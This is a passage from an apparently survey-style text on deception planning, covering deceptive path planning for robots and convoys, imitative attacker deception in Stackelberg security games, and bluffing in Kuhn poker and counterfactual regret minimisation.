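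The solution is to make the first part of the plan the same for every goal, which brings the likelihood ratio to 1. If the traveller always goes straight to the tie point, even an observer who knows this learns nothing about the goal until the traveller turns. This adds about 3 km to the journey whichever goal is real. The same straight route does not deceive Masters and Sardina's naive observer when the traveller is bound for the nearer goal, so the best route against one observer can be a poor one against another. Price and colleagues describe another method, by Kulkarni and colleagues, that generates the same plan for every goal and departs from it only at the last possible moment. The textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) treats this stronger aim separately, as secure goal obfuscation.

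### Planning a few steps at a time

More recent work gives the deceiver finer control over what the observer believes. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of deception. Diversionary deception leads the observer to any wrong conclusion about the deceiver's goals, targeted deception leads her to infer a particular false set of goals, and equivocal deception makes a false set seem exactly as likely as the real one. Each may require the deceiver to give up some performance on its main task.

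When a planner works out the whole route in advance, an unexpected obstacle or a change of destination can force it to start again. To address this, the planner in *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) looks only a few steps ahead. It lists the possible sequences of moves and gives each a cost, which is lower if the moves approach the real goal or serve the deception. It then picks a sequence at random, with probability proportional to e^(−λ × cost), carries out some of it and repeats. A high λ (lambda) makes the lowest-cost sequences much more likely, and a low one makes the route less predictable.

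To exaggerate, the planner rewards moves towards a false goal for a set time. To create ambiguity, it penalises any difference between the distances to the real and false goals, which draws the traveller to the line midway between them. Whether this is ambiguous depends on the observer. If the false goal is further from the start, Masters and Sardina's observer will judge it more likely when the traveller is equally far from both goals, because the traveller has completed more of the journey to the false one.

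In simulators, the planner steered around obstacles while continuing to feint, and it tracked moving false goals. With λ at 12, its routes stayed close to a route that another method had optimised from start to finish, and with λ at 4 they spread out around it. The tests recorded where the travellers went but did not measure how often a goal recognition program would have mistaken their goals.

Looking a short way ahead keeps the computation small for one traveller. With four directions to choose from and three steps to plan, there are 64 sequences. Planning for a team whose members have to coordinate is much harder, because the planner has to consider combinations of their sequences. Two travellers have 4,096 combinations and four have nearly 17 million, although a practical planner would skip most of them.

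In one team example, a volleyball attack, three runners threaten one side of the net while a fourth keeps a path open on the other side, where the real attack will come. In 500 runs, the program produced this pattern without fixed roles for the runners. But Fang and colleagues modelled only a passive observer, so a blocker who knew the rule could defend the side with one runner.

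## Deceptive routes against people, learning observers and pursuers

Masters and Sardina's best routes fooled the observer every time because the planner had the observer's formula in advance. Other observers may use a different formula, suspect a trick, remember earlier trips or act before the trip is over.

### Robots reaching for bottles

*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015) reports seven studies of how people deceive through movement and how they react when a robot does it. The robot was either a dot on a screen moving towards one of several goals or a mechanical arm reaching for one of two bottles.

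In the first study, six people drew misleading paths for the dot. In 67 per cent of cases they exaggerated, sending the dot conspicuously towards the wrong goal before turning to the real one. In 14 per cent they switched back and forth between the goals, and in about 5 per cent they kept the path ambiguous for as long as possible. Exaggeration is simulation, and the other two strategies are dissimulation.

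The researchers' program imitates all three strategies. It assumes that the observer expects efficient movement and gives each goal a probability proportional to

prior probability × e^(−extra cost)

where the extra cost is the cost so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from here, minus the lowest cost of the whole trip. To exaggerate, the program starts with the direct path and bends it a little at a time so that the decoy becomes more probable over the whole movement. To create ambiguity, it reduces the difference between the two goals' probabilities instead.

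In the second study, 234 people each watched part of one path and guessed the goal. The program's exaggerated path deceived them nearly as well as a professional animator's. But near the end, 65 per cent of those watching the program's path guessed correctly, because its smooth curve revealed the turn early. A novice's path, in which the dot hovered around the wrong goal, fooled people for longer.

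In a third study, with 313 people, exaggeration was the most deceptive strategy, followed by ambiguity and then switching. Many people who watched the ambiguous path were sure the dot was heading for one goal, although it was moving straight up the middle. A path that merely hides the true goal from the model observer can therefore give a person a false belief.

People do not always recognise deception even after it has worked. Twelve people played a game in which they had to guess which bottle a robot arm would take and grab it first. After one deceptive reach, seven thought the robot had misled them on purpose. Three of the other five attributed the movement to the way the arm had to bend, which would give them little reason to be suspicious next time.

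### The same trick six times

The seventh study tested repeated deception. Fifty-one people watched six trips, guessed the goal halfway through each and then saw where the dot went. One group always saw exaggerated paths and another always saw ambiguous ones.

A third group saw a robot that used a mixed strategy from a small zero-sum game. In the game, the robot points to either the decoy or the real goal, and the person either trusts or distrusts it. With two goals, if the robot always lies, anyone who notices can work out the real goal. At equilibrium the robot lies half the time, so no guessing strategy is right more than half the time on average. Because people do not expect deception at first, the robot lied on the first trip and used the mixed strategy after that.

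Exaggeration deceived everyone on the first trip, while ambiguity deceived about 40 per cent. By the sixth trip, exaggeration had become so much less effective that ambiguity was significantly better. Over all six trips, the two did not differ significantly, and the mixed strategy did better than both.

Some of that lead was luck. The robot lied on trips 1, 2, 4 and 6, so a person who always trusted it would have been wrong 67 per cent of the time. If a fair coin had decided whether it lied on each trip after the first, that person would have been wrong 58 per cent of the time on average. Dragan and colleagues expect the mixed and ambiguous strategies to become indistinguishable over many more trips.

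### Finding the best detour

A method that adjusts a path in small steps can get stuck on a mediocre solution, especially around obstacles. Savas, Verginis and Topcu find the best route for a given observer model in *Deceptive Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2022), even when the outcome of each action is uncertain, as in traffic.

Their observer expects the traveller to prefer short routes but not always to take the shortest. The larger the number α (alpha), the more inefficiency she expects. Suppose a convoy has come 4 km closer to one town and 5 km closer to another, and there is only one sensible road to each. If the towns were equally likely at first, the odds in favour of the second are now roughly e^(1/α). With α at 1 she gives it a probability of 73 per cent, and with α at 10 only 52 per cent. An observer who expects very inefficient travel learns almost nothing from movement,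 so trying to mislead her is pointless and the planner takes the shortest route.

The planner gives every place a deception cost based on what the observer would believe if she saw the traveller there. For exaggeration, the cost is

1 + P(real goal) − P(most likely false goal)

If the observer assigns a probability of 20 per cent to the real goal and 70 per cent to a decoy, the cost is 0.5. If the probabilities are reversed, the cost is 1.5. When the aim is ambiguity, the cost is the sum of the differences in probability between all pairs of goals.

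The planner then solves a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The unknowns are the expected number of times the traveller takes each action in each place. The program minimises the total deception cost, while requiring the traveller to leave each place as often as it enters and to have the highest possible chance of reaching the real goal. The deception cost is zero wherever the observer is certain that a decoy is the real goal, so the traveller could linger there indefinitely. A second linear program therefore finds the quickest of the equally deceptive solutions.

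Savas and colleagues tested exaggerated routes on 320 people, using a nine-by-nine grid with obstacles and two goals. Each person saw the first 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of one route. Their new route led people to guess the wrong goal about 10 times as often as the shortest route did, and twice as often as Dragan and colleagues' route. Going to the decoy first, as in Masters and Sardina's simplest strategy, was also significantly more deceptive than the shortest route and Dragan and colleagues' route.

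A second test, with 240 people and four goals, showed the weakness of going to the decoy first. The rule chose the decoy nearest the real goal, which made its route identical to the shortest one. The new route was significantly more deceptive than that route. It did no better than Dragan and colleagues' method on people's first guesses, but when people also made a second guess, both guesses were wrong significantly more often with the new route.

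Each test used one map, and neither included Masters and Sardina's better strategy of removing truthful places from the map. Cutting every route at a percentage of its own length may favour long detours, because a traveller halfway through a detour can still be far from its goal. Nobody saw more than one route, so the results apply only to first encounters.

The linear program can also include a deadline. On a map of Manhattan with real traffic data, Savas and colleagues required an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time. With 30 minutes allowed, the planner took a shortest route and did not deceive. With 40 minutes, it headed for the decoy first.

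### Suspicious observers

How easily an observer is deceived depends on more than the formula she uses to infer goals. In 2021, Masters, Kirley and Smith developed an extended model of goal recognition for strategic deception. According to Cao and colleagues, it examines the effect of factors such as perception and memory. Simpler models assume that the observer sees every step and forgets nothing relevant.

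A suspicious observer also needs some sign that a traveller may be deceiving her. In a 2019 model by Masters and Sardina, one such sign is irrationality, which means that the traveller's actions make poor progress towards every possible goal. A deceiver can avoid showing this sign by making reasonable progress towards several goals at once. The "ambiguity model" in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best.

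The program first learns, for each possible goal, how much future reward to expect from each action in each place. It then measures how far a route falls short of the best one for each goal. Suppose the shortfalls for three equally likely goals are 0, 1 and 3. The model observer weights the goals by e^0, e^(−1) and e^(−3), which gives probabilities of about 71, 26 and 4 per cent. At each step, the program considers only actions that make progress towards the real goal, and chooses the one that leaves these probabilities as even as possible. It drops any false goal that the traveller is now moving away from, because trying to keep every goal plausible makes the traveller zigzag.

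Ambiguous routes had a modest effect on a naive goal recognition program. Averaged over each route, the real goal led the strongest false goal by 0.24 on honest routes and 0.16 on ambiguous ones. A second model, which adds irrational moves, reduced the lead to 0.009 at its strongest setting, but some of its routes were more than four times as long as the direct one.

The researchers also showed routes to 69 people and warned them that the traveller might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the route, people guessed the destination little better than chance, even when the traveller was honest. With three possible goals, after three-quarters of the route, they were better at identifying the destination of an ambiguous route than of an honest one, by less than three percentage points. Deception worked better with five goals.

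In the early stages, people on average thought a false destination more likely than the real one, even when the route was honest. The researchers suspect that people mistook the honest movement for a feint, but the experiment had no unwarned group to show whether suspicion caused the error. People may also have been worse than the program at judging which routes were efficient.

### An observer retrained after every trip

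The ambiguity model learns against an observer that does not learn. Cao and colleagues used the model as a starting point for a repeated contest in which both sides adjust after every trip. Their observer is a neural network trained to recognise destinations from shortest routes. On each trip it sees the first 40 to 60 per cent of the route and assigns a probability to each of five goals. For each method, they ran 100 contests of 400 trips, on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares.

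The planner begins by imitating about 10,000 routes from the ambiguity model, and then updates itself at two levels:

1. After every trip, it adjusts its route-choosing policy. It receives a reward for reaching the goal, pays for distance, and earns a bonus proportional to 1 minus the probability that the observer gave to the true goal. If the observer was 80 per cent sure of the true goal, the planner gets a fifth of the full bonus. It also loses points if the observer's probabilities are far from equal.
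2. After every two trips, it adjusts the policy from which the next pair of updates will start. The aim is a starting point that will still work after both sides have made their next adjustments.

The second level is meant to remove the lag that builds up when a planner only corrects itself after each trip.

The ambiguity model deceived well at first because the observer had seen only honest routes. But its routes hardly varied, and the observer soon learned them. The planner with only trip-by-trip updates also became predictable. The two-level planner kept the probability of the true goal lowest throughout, on both grids, and its last deceptive point was fewer steps from the goal. Its routes were slightly longer and became more varied over the contest. With the second update applied after every trip, it did about as badly as the planner without that update. Waiting too many trips between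 these updates also made it slightly less effective.

Cao and colleagues prove that their method can anticipate the observer, but the proof relies on a term for how the traveller's next route will change her model. Calculating this term exactly would require her learning rule, which the traveller does not know, and the program uses an approximation that ignores some second-order effects. Part of the planner's success may therefore come from varying the routes rather than from anticipating the observer. Varied routes may also deceive this observer unusually easily, since she adjusts to only the latest trip each time. An observer who kept retraining on all the earlier trips might recognise a trick when it was reused.

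The most generous assumption is that, after every trip, the traveller receives the exact probabilities that the observer gave to all five goals. A real convoy might find out where the assassin waited, which reveals the controller's best guess but not her confidence in it. A careful controller could also occasionally send the assassin to the wrong place to mislead the planner. Cao and colleagues did not test how much of the advantage remains with poorer feedback.

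They also did not compare their planner with one that needs no feedback because it makes the first part of the route the same for every goal. Against this observer, the shared part would have to cover up to 60 per cent of the trip, so the route might be long.

### Pursuit

When the observer chases the traveller, a more practical measure of success is whether the traveller arrives first. Nichols, Jimenez and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, simulated a vehicle delivering valuable cargo to one of five places while a pirate tried to get there before it. Both moved at the same speed, and the pirate started near the middle of the five places. Once a second, the pirate received a neural network's prediction of the most likely destination.

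The vehicle's planner builds many possible routes from random points and keeps the cheapest. To make it deceptive, the researchers discounted stretches of road that would mislead a neural network like the pirate's. A metre of road costs

1 − α × deception score

where α here sets the weight on deception. With α at 0.4 and a deception score of 0.5, a metre counts as only 80 centimetres. Averaged over whole routes, the observer's accuracy fell from 46 per cent on ordinary routes to 10 per cent on the best deceptive ones, which were at most 16 per cent longer than optimal.

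Over 500 trips with each kind of route, the vehicle beat the pirate on 52.8 per cent of ordinary routes, 75.4 per cent of routes that pointed to a false goal and 74 per cent of ambiguous ones. Deception roughly halved the pirate's success rate. But the pirate's network was trained only on ordinary routes, did not allow for deception and never learned from its failures.

Cao and colleagues repeated the pursuit with observers that had learned. They used the travellers and observers from after 50, 200 and 400 trips and ran 100 pursuits for each combination, with pirates starting at random positions. Every method lost more travellers as the observer gained experience. The two-level planner had the lowest capture rate at each stage, and anticipation or variety made its rate rise most slowly but did not prevent the rise.

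### Blocking the road

In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (Suttle, Milzman and colleagues, 2025), the observer can also change the map by placing an obstacle at one of several points. She chooses the point where she expects it to lengthen the trip most, and the traveller then takes the shortest remaining route. Her beliefs matter to the traveller because they determine where she places the obstacle.

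Suppose a convoy is really heading north, and the controller can block either the north road or the south road. The trip would take this many minutes:

| | Convoy heading north | Convoy heading south |
|---|---|---|
| Controller blocks the north road | 16 | 10 |
| Controller blocks the south road | 10 | 12 |

If p is the probability she gives to north, she expects a trip of 10 + 6p minutes if she blocks the north road and 12 − 2p if she blocks the south road. She therefore blocks the north road whenever p is above 25 per cent. A perfectly ambiguous route would not help the convoy, because it leaves p at 50 per cent and she still blocks the north road. The convoy has to get p below 25 per cent, and lowering it further gains nothing.

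Suttle and colleagues turn this reasoning into two objectives. The first minimises the delay the observer expects to cause with her best obstacle, which in the example means bringing p close to 25 per cent. The second minimises the trip time that her choice would actually produce, which means pushing p below 25 per cent. The planner uses Savas and colleagues' observer model and linear programs, but replaces their deception costs with one of these objectives.

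The researchers compared the new planner on two small grids with Savas and colleagues' method and with a conservative planner that prepares for the worst obstacle the observer could place. Savas and colleagues' method sometimes took detours to confuse the observer about goals that no obstacle could affect, while the new planner ignored those goals.

The new planner's advantage depended on timing. Each grid had a "critical deception window", when a small movement could greatly change the observer's beliefs and her choice of obstacle greatly affected the trip. The window covered steps 1 to 5 on the first grid and steps 19 to 30 on the second. Inside it, the new planner generally matched or beat the alternatives, although Savas and colleagues' ambiguous routes did better after step 26 on the second grid. Outside it, the ambiguous routes did better on the first grid, and results on the second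 were mixed. A traveller who does not know when the obstacle will come therefore cannot count on the new planner's advantage.

This observer acts, but she still assumes that the convoy is heading where its movement suggests. If she knew the planner's objective, she could infer from an approach to the south that the convoy was going north, and block the north road. The conservative planner's routes are often longer than necessary, but its worst-case guarantee does not depend on what she believes. When Suttle and colleagues gave deception the most weight relative to distance in their own planner, it chose about the same routes as the conservative planner.

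## Misleading a defender who learns from attacks

In the last two sections, observers tried to infer where a traveller was going. A defender who faces repeated attacks also needs to know what the attacker values, because those values determine which targets it will choose. An attacker that hides its values can weaken the defence against every later attack.

In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy and the other (the follower) responds after seeing it. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender leads. She has fewer guards than targets, so she commits to a random patrol that protects each target with a fixed probability. The attacker watches long enough to learn these probabilities, then picks the target with the highest expected value. He still doesn't know where the guards will be on a given day. Hespanha's objection that games of commitment presuppose trust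 in the leader does not apply here, because the attacker relies on his own surveillance. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) reports that Los Angeles airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshal Service use scheduling systems based on such games.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose a defender has one guard for two targets. If an attack succeeds, she loses 1 at target 1 or 2 at target 2, and the attacker gains 3 at target 1 or 1 at target 2. If the attacker chooses the guarded target, neither side gains or loses anything.

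If the guard is at target 1 with probability p, the attacker expects 3(1 − p) from attacking target 1 and p from attacking target 2. These are equal when p is 0.75. When p is below 0.75, the attacker chooses target 1, so the defender wants p as high as possible within that range. Above 0.75, the attacker switches to target 2 and the defender loses at least 1.5. Her best patrol therefore guards target 1 three quarters of the time, or very slightly less so that the attacker still prefers target 1. The attacker then expects 0.75 and the defender expects to lose 0.25.

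A defender who doesn't know the attacker's values can look for the switching point by trial and error. When she guards target 1 for 60 per cent of the time, the attacker chooses that target. When she raises this to 80 per cent, it chooses target 2. She then tests rates in between until she finds that the attacker switches at 75 per cent. Algorithms for larger games also try a series of patrols and observe the responses, and they depend on the attacker responding honestly.

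Now suppose the attacker responds as though both targets were worth 1. When the guard spends 60 per cent of the time at target 1, the attacker attacks target 2 and expects 0.6 instead of 1.2. The defender concludes that the switching point is 50 per cent and adopts that patrol. The attacker then attacks target 1 and expects 1.5, while the defender expects to lose 0.5. The deception lowers the attacker's expected payoff by 0.6 in that one trial and raises it by 0.75 in every later round.

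Researchers call this imitative deception. It is a form of simulation, since the defender ends up believing in values that the attacker doesn't have. She can't discover the deception from the attacks alone, because an attacker who really valued both targets at 1 would make the same attacks, so the likelihood ratio between the two is 1 however many attacks she sees.

Gan and colleagues use a similar example in which both targets cost the defender 1, and there the equal values are the best lie. With losses of 1 and 2, the attacker can do better:

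| Values the attacker imitates | Guard at target 1 | Attacker's true expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 (the truth) | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | 33% | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 3 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The values in the third row are the defender's own losses, so the attacker is pretending that the game is zero-sum. In the last row it exaggerates too much. The defender now expects to lose less by letting the attack fall on target 2, which she guards three quarters of the time, and the attacker has to attack that target to keep up the pretence.

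### How far the attacker can push

A maximin strategy gives a player the best worst case. In the example, it puts the guard at target 1 a third of the time, so the defender loses 0.67 whichever target the attacker chooses. Gan and colleagues prove that in every security game of this kind, an attacker who can imitate any values has an optimal lie that leads the defender to her maximin patrol, which she could have calculated without observing any attacks.

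*Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (Nguyen and Xu, 2019) proves the same result and explains the limit. The attacker wants as little protection as possible at the target it will attack. But if the defender expected to lose more there than at another guarded target, she would move some protection there from the other target. The attacker can therefore reduce protection only until the defender's loss there reaches the maximin level.

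The true values determine only which target the attacker then chooses. In one of Nguyen and Xu's examples, a single guard protects three targets. If the attacker is honest, the guard splits its time equally among them. The attacker's best lie leads the defender to leave the third target unguarded, which raises the attacker's expected gain from 1/3 to 1 and lowers the defender's from 1/3 to 0. If the game is truly zero-sum, the attacker gains nothing by lying, because the defender would play maximin anyway.

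An unrestricted lie is easy to construct. The attacker calculates the maximin patrol, picks the target it likes best under that patrol, and acts as if its values mirrored the defender's losses, with a small adjustment if its chosen target is unguarded. A lie is harder to construct when it is restricted, for example because the defender knows roughly what each target is worth to the attacker. Nguyen and Xu's program for this case took exponentially longer as the number of targets grew, but it still solved games with 160 targets in under eight minutes.

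Outside security games, the best lie need not lead to the maximin strategy. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that a follower can bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least her maximin payoff, and no others. The follower cooperates when the leader plays the strategy it wants, and answers more tempting strategies in the way that hurts her most. The leader might notice if no consistent set of preferences could produce these responses, but the paper also shows that the follower can always find false payoffs that make its behaviour look like ordinary self-interest, and can compute the best ones in polynomial time.

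The follower's gain from lying has no general limit. In one example game, the leader earns 1 only if both players pick their first option. The follower's first option earns it 1 only if the leader picks her second, while its second option earns it a fixed amount whatever she does. If that amount is 0.1, the leader can pick her first option 90 per cent of the time before the follower switches to its second, so on average she earns 0.9 and the follower earns 0.1. If the follower pretends that the amount is 0.99, she can pick her first option only 1 per cent of the time, so she earns 0.01 and the follower earns 0.99.

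### Patrols that do not depend on the attacker's honesty

The simplest defence is to play maximin from the start. In the two-target example, this guarantees a loss of no more than 0.67 whatever the attacker values, but it gives up the chance of losing only 0.25 to an honest attacker. Defenders who know a range for the attacker's values, or how probable each set of values is, can use that to calculate a patrol instead. Gan and colleagues note that such patrols are immune to manipulation because the defender learns nothing from the attacks, but that this also makes them weaker.

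A defender who trusts what she learns also loses no more than 0.67 per round once she has settled on a patrol, but only as long as the attacker keeps up its pretence. Suppose an attacker who values both targets at 1 imitates values of 3 and 1 until the defender guards target 1 three quarters of the time. If it then attacks target 2, it expects to gain 0.75 instead of the 0.5 it could get honestly, and her expected loss is 1.5. Gan and colleagues leave such switches out of their model because switching would reveal the deception. That is reasonable in a long contest, but an attacker planning one last large attack wouldn't mind being found out.

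### Committing to a policy

The defender can also change how she responds to what she learns. In Gan and colleagues' model, she commits to a policy that specifies a patrol for each set of values the attacker might appear to have. The attacker knows the policy and chooses which values to imitate.

Suppose the defender knows that the attacker values targets 1 and 2 at either 3 and 1 or 1 and 2. If it behaves like the first type, she guards target 1 three quarters of the time, as before. If it behaves like the second, she uses the maximin patrol but guards target 2 very slightly less. A real second type would then attack target 2, and she would still lose about 0.67. A first type pretending to be the second would also have to attack target 2 and would expect only about 0.33, so it does better to behave honestly and get 0.75. Guarding target 2 slightly less adds almost nothing to the defender's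 loss, because under the maximin patrol she loses about the same whichever target the attacker chooses.

The defender loses more if the attacker might also value both targets at 1. The best patrol against that type would give the impostor an expected payoff of 1.5. The defender can either allow this and lose 0.5 to the impostor instead of 0.25, or steer the new type towards target 2 and lose about 1 to it instead of 0.5.

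Gan and colleagues look for the policy that gives the best compromise. For each type of attacker, they divide the defender's payoff under a policy by what she would have got from an honest attacker of that type, and they choose the policy that maximises the lowest of these ratios. For security games with a finite list of types, their algorithm finds this policy in polynomial time, and no attacker gains by lying under it. No policy can guarantee the defender more than her maximin payoff against an attacker whose interests really are opposed to hers.

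In other Stackelberg games, finding the best policy is much harder. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) proves that even approximating it well is NP-hard, so probably no efficient general method exists. The problem can be solved efficiently if the leader can randomise over outcomes and uses only policies that reward honesty.

When the defender has no list of types, Gan and colleagues suggest a rule based on the way people make mistakes. Her usual patrol leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets, and she nudges it towards the one that suits her best. Under the new rule, she sometimes nudges it towards the others. This makes no difference to an honest attacker but reduces what an impostor gains. In the two-target example, an attacker pretending that the game is zero-sum would be steered to each target half the time, so its expected gain would fall from 2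 to 1.17. That is still more than it could get by being honest, so the rule doesn't prevent this lie.

Gan and colleagues tested these policies on random games with up to 100 attacker types. Ignoring manipulation made little difference to the defender when the types were random. But when they added a type with interests exactly opposed to the defender's, every other type had a reason to imitate it, and a defender who ignored manipulation did much worse. The best policy sometimes recovered nearly all of that loss. The second set of results is probably the better guide to security, where an attacker who only wants to do as much damage as possible is plausible.

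### When learning still pays

Learning from a strategic opponent can still be useful despite these results. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) proves that in random Stackelberg games, the probability that a leader can gain by learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows, even if the follower plans ahead as well as the leader does. Economists have proved that a seller who repeatedly faces the same patient, strategic buyer can't do better than to charge one fixed price throughout, but the paper argues that pricing is an exception.

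Their leader differs from Gan and colleagues' naive defender in two ways. First, she commits in advance to how she will respond in every round, so she has already allowed for lies. Second, she knows how probable each type is and maximises her average payoff instead of her worst case. Albert and colleagues note that earlier work on the worst case found a fixed policy to be best. A security agency with little idea of who might attack is closer to that worst-case setting. Computing the leader's best policy is NP-hard, but a simpler policy that learns for a few rounds and then exploits that knowledge did well in their simulators.

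The harm a deceiver does also depends on how much it is willing to sacrifice. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) studies a leader who sets incentives, as a tax authority does, and a follower with a limited budget for departing from its best immediate response. Over T rounds, the leader's total loss from not knowing the follower's type grows in proportion to the larger of log T and the budget, up to a maximum proportional to T. A simple learning rule achieves this rate, and no rule can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The leader's average loss per round shrinks towards zero if the budget stays small, but not if it grows in proportion to T. Güçlü and colleagues also found a case in which a little manipulation helped the leader, because it partly cancelled a bias in her learning rule.

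A defender may not even be able to learn which types of attacker exist. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, consider a leader who meets a follower of a random type in each round, knows nothing about the possible payoffs and sees only the followers' responses. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee that her average shortfall relative to the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero, even if every follower is honest. This is a serious problem for policies that need a list of types.

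Attackers can also mislead a defender without any of them pretending. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) gives an example with two types of attacker who switch targets at different levels of protection. By choosing which type attacks each round, an adversary can repeatedly mislead a defender who relies on past attack frequencies into choosing a poor patrol.

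Other researchers look for learning algorithms that nobody can manipulate. A learner has low "swap regret" if she could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another, such as guarding target 2 whenever she had guarded target 1. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) describes results showing that low swap regret, suitably defined, is necessary and sufficient to resist manipulation in several classes of game.

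*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) defines an algorithm as resistant to manipulation if an opponent can't keep gaining more than it would by committing to a strategy first. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an attacker can sometimes gain as much by committing first as by lying. In the two-target example, an attacker who committed to attacking target 1 just under two thirds of the time would make it best for the defender to guard target 2. The attacker would then expect a payoff of almost 2, the same as from its best lie.

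Defenders can exploit learners too, even without decoys. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the follower is a learning program that favours options whose record is good or uncertain. The leader first makes one option rewarding, then changes her strategy so that it no longer suits the follower, but the follower keeps choosing it for a while. In a defined class of games, she does better this way than by committing to the best fixed strategy.

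### Evidence from people and the field

The experiments on imitative deception by Gan and colleagues and by Nguyen and Xu used randomly generated games and attackers who calculated perfectly. They show how much a deceiver could gain, but not whether real attackers try. A human attacker would have to estimate the defender's losses, work out a suitable lie and pass up good targets until the defender had finished learning. Many attackers strike only once or twice, so they have little reason to do this. *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) still assumes that followers, the attackers in a security game, ignore future rounds, and it defends that assumption for security games.

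Wildlife protection is the most natural place to look for evidence of this kind of deception, because rangers record signs of poaching on their patrols and use them to predict where poachers will go next. Nguyen and Xu cite a controlled field test of one such program from 2017. But a program could predict attacks accurately and still be learning from poachers who were misleading it, since a poacher who consistently acts as if he had different aims is just as predictable as one who follows his real aims. To find out whether this was happening, researchers would need independent evidence of what the poachers wanted, such as the prices that different animal products fetch.

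## Bluffing and hidden pieces in poker and Stratego

A defender who uses a maximin patrol doesn't need to know whether the attacker is lying. The strongest poker programs rely on the same principle, and they also bluff, although their programmers never coded them to deceive. The reason is easiest to see in a game with three cards.

### Three-card poker

Kuhn (1950), in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, solved a game with a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players each put 1 unit into the pot and draw a card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player bets 1 unit or passes. After a bet, the second player either calls (matches the bet) or folds and loses the unit already in the pot. After a pass, the second player passes or bets, and the first player calls or folds if there was a bet. If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins 1 unit from the other player, or 2 if there was a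 bet.

Some choices are obvious. A player with the King never folds, and one with the Jack never calls. Betting with the Queen gains nothing, because only the King would call. The players still have to decide how often to bluff with the Jack and how often to call with the Queen.

Suppose the first player always bets with the King and bluffs with the Jack with probability b. A second player with the Queen loses 1 by folding. Calling wins 2 against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, so it is exactly as good as folding when

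(2b − 2) / (1 + b) = −1

which gives b = 1/3. If the first player bluffed more often, the second player would call with every Queen, and if less often, with none.

Now suppose the second player calls with the Queen with probability c. A first player with the Jack loses 1 by passing. A bluff loses 2 to the King, and against the Queen it loses 2 after a call and wins 1 after a fold. Bluffing and passing are equally good when

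½ × (−2) + ½ × (1 − 3c) = −1

so c is also 1/3. By the same reasoning, after a pass the second player bluffs with the Jack a third of the time, and the first player calls with the Queen two thirds of the time. The six possible deals then have these average results:

| First player's card | Second player's card | First player's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | −2/3 |
| Jack | King | −4/3 |
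| Queen | Jack | +1 |
| Queen | King | −5/3 |
| King | Jack | +1 |
| King | Queen | +4/3 |

The results add up to −1/3. The deals are equally likely, so the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand, which Kuhn plausibly attributes to having to act first.

The first player has other equilibrium strategies, which sometimes pass with the King to hide its strength. In all of them, the first player bluffs with the Jack a third as often as it bets with the King. The value of bluffing depends on the size of the bet. If a bet is 2 units instead of 1, a bluff with the Jack loses 3 to the King and wins at most 1 from the Queen, so it averages −1 at best, which is no better than passing. Kuhn found an equilibrium for this case in which nobody bluffs.

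A second player who calls one time in three when holding a Queen never has to judge whether a particular bet is a bluff. A first player holding a Jack loses an average of 1 whether they bluff always, never or in any other pattern. The second player will still lose some hands to bluffs, just as Hespanha's attacker sometimes struck the stronger target, but no pattern of bluffing can make their average result worse.

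### Learning to bluff from regret

Algebra is enough for a game with so few choices. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has almost 10^18 possible states. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007), introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays both sides of a game over and over:

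1. It groups together the positions that a player can't tell apart, such as all those where the first player holds the Jack and nobody has acted. At first it chooses actions at random in every group.
2. After each round, it works out what each action in a group would have earned on average. It weights the result by how likely the cards and the opponent's moves were to lead there.
3. It subtracts what the current strategy would have earned there, and adds the difference to a running total, the action's regret.
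4. In the next round, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions with negative regret. If no action has positive regret, it chooses at random.
5. After many rounds, it averages the strategies it has used.

Suppose the second player currently folds every Queen and the first player bluffs with half its Jacks. Bluffing with a Jack earns an average of −0.5 and passing earns −1, so the current mixture earns −0.75. Because bluffing earns more than the mixture, the first player's regret for not bluffing rises, and it bluffs more often. The second player's regret for not calling with Queens then rises, so it calls more often, which makes bluffing less profitable. The two strategies may keep shifting in response to each other, but their averages approach an equilibrium.

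The program never computes what the opponent believes. It bluffs with some Jacks because that earned more than never bluffing. This makes it a borderline case of deception planning, since a bluff works only because the opponent is uncertain, but the program tracks only winnings.

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching away from their own average strategy. The guaranteed limit on average regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

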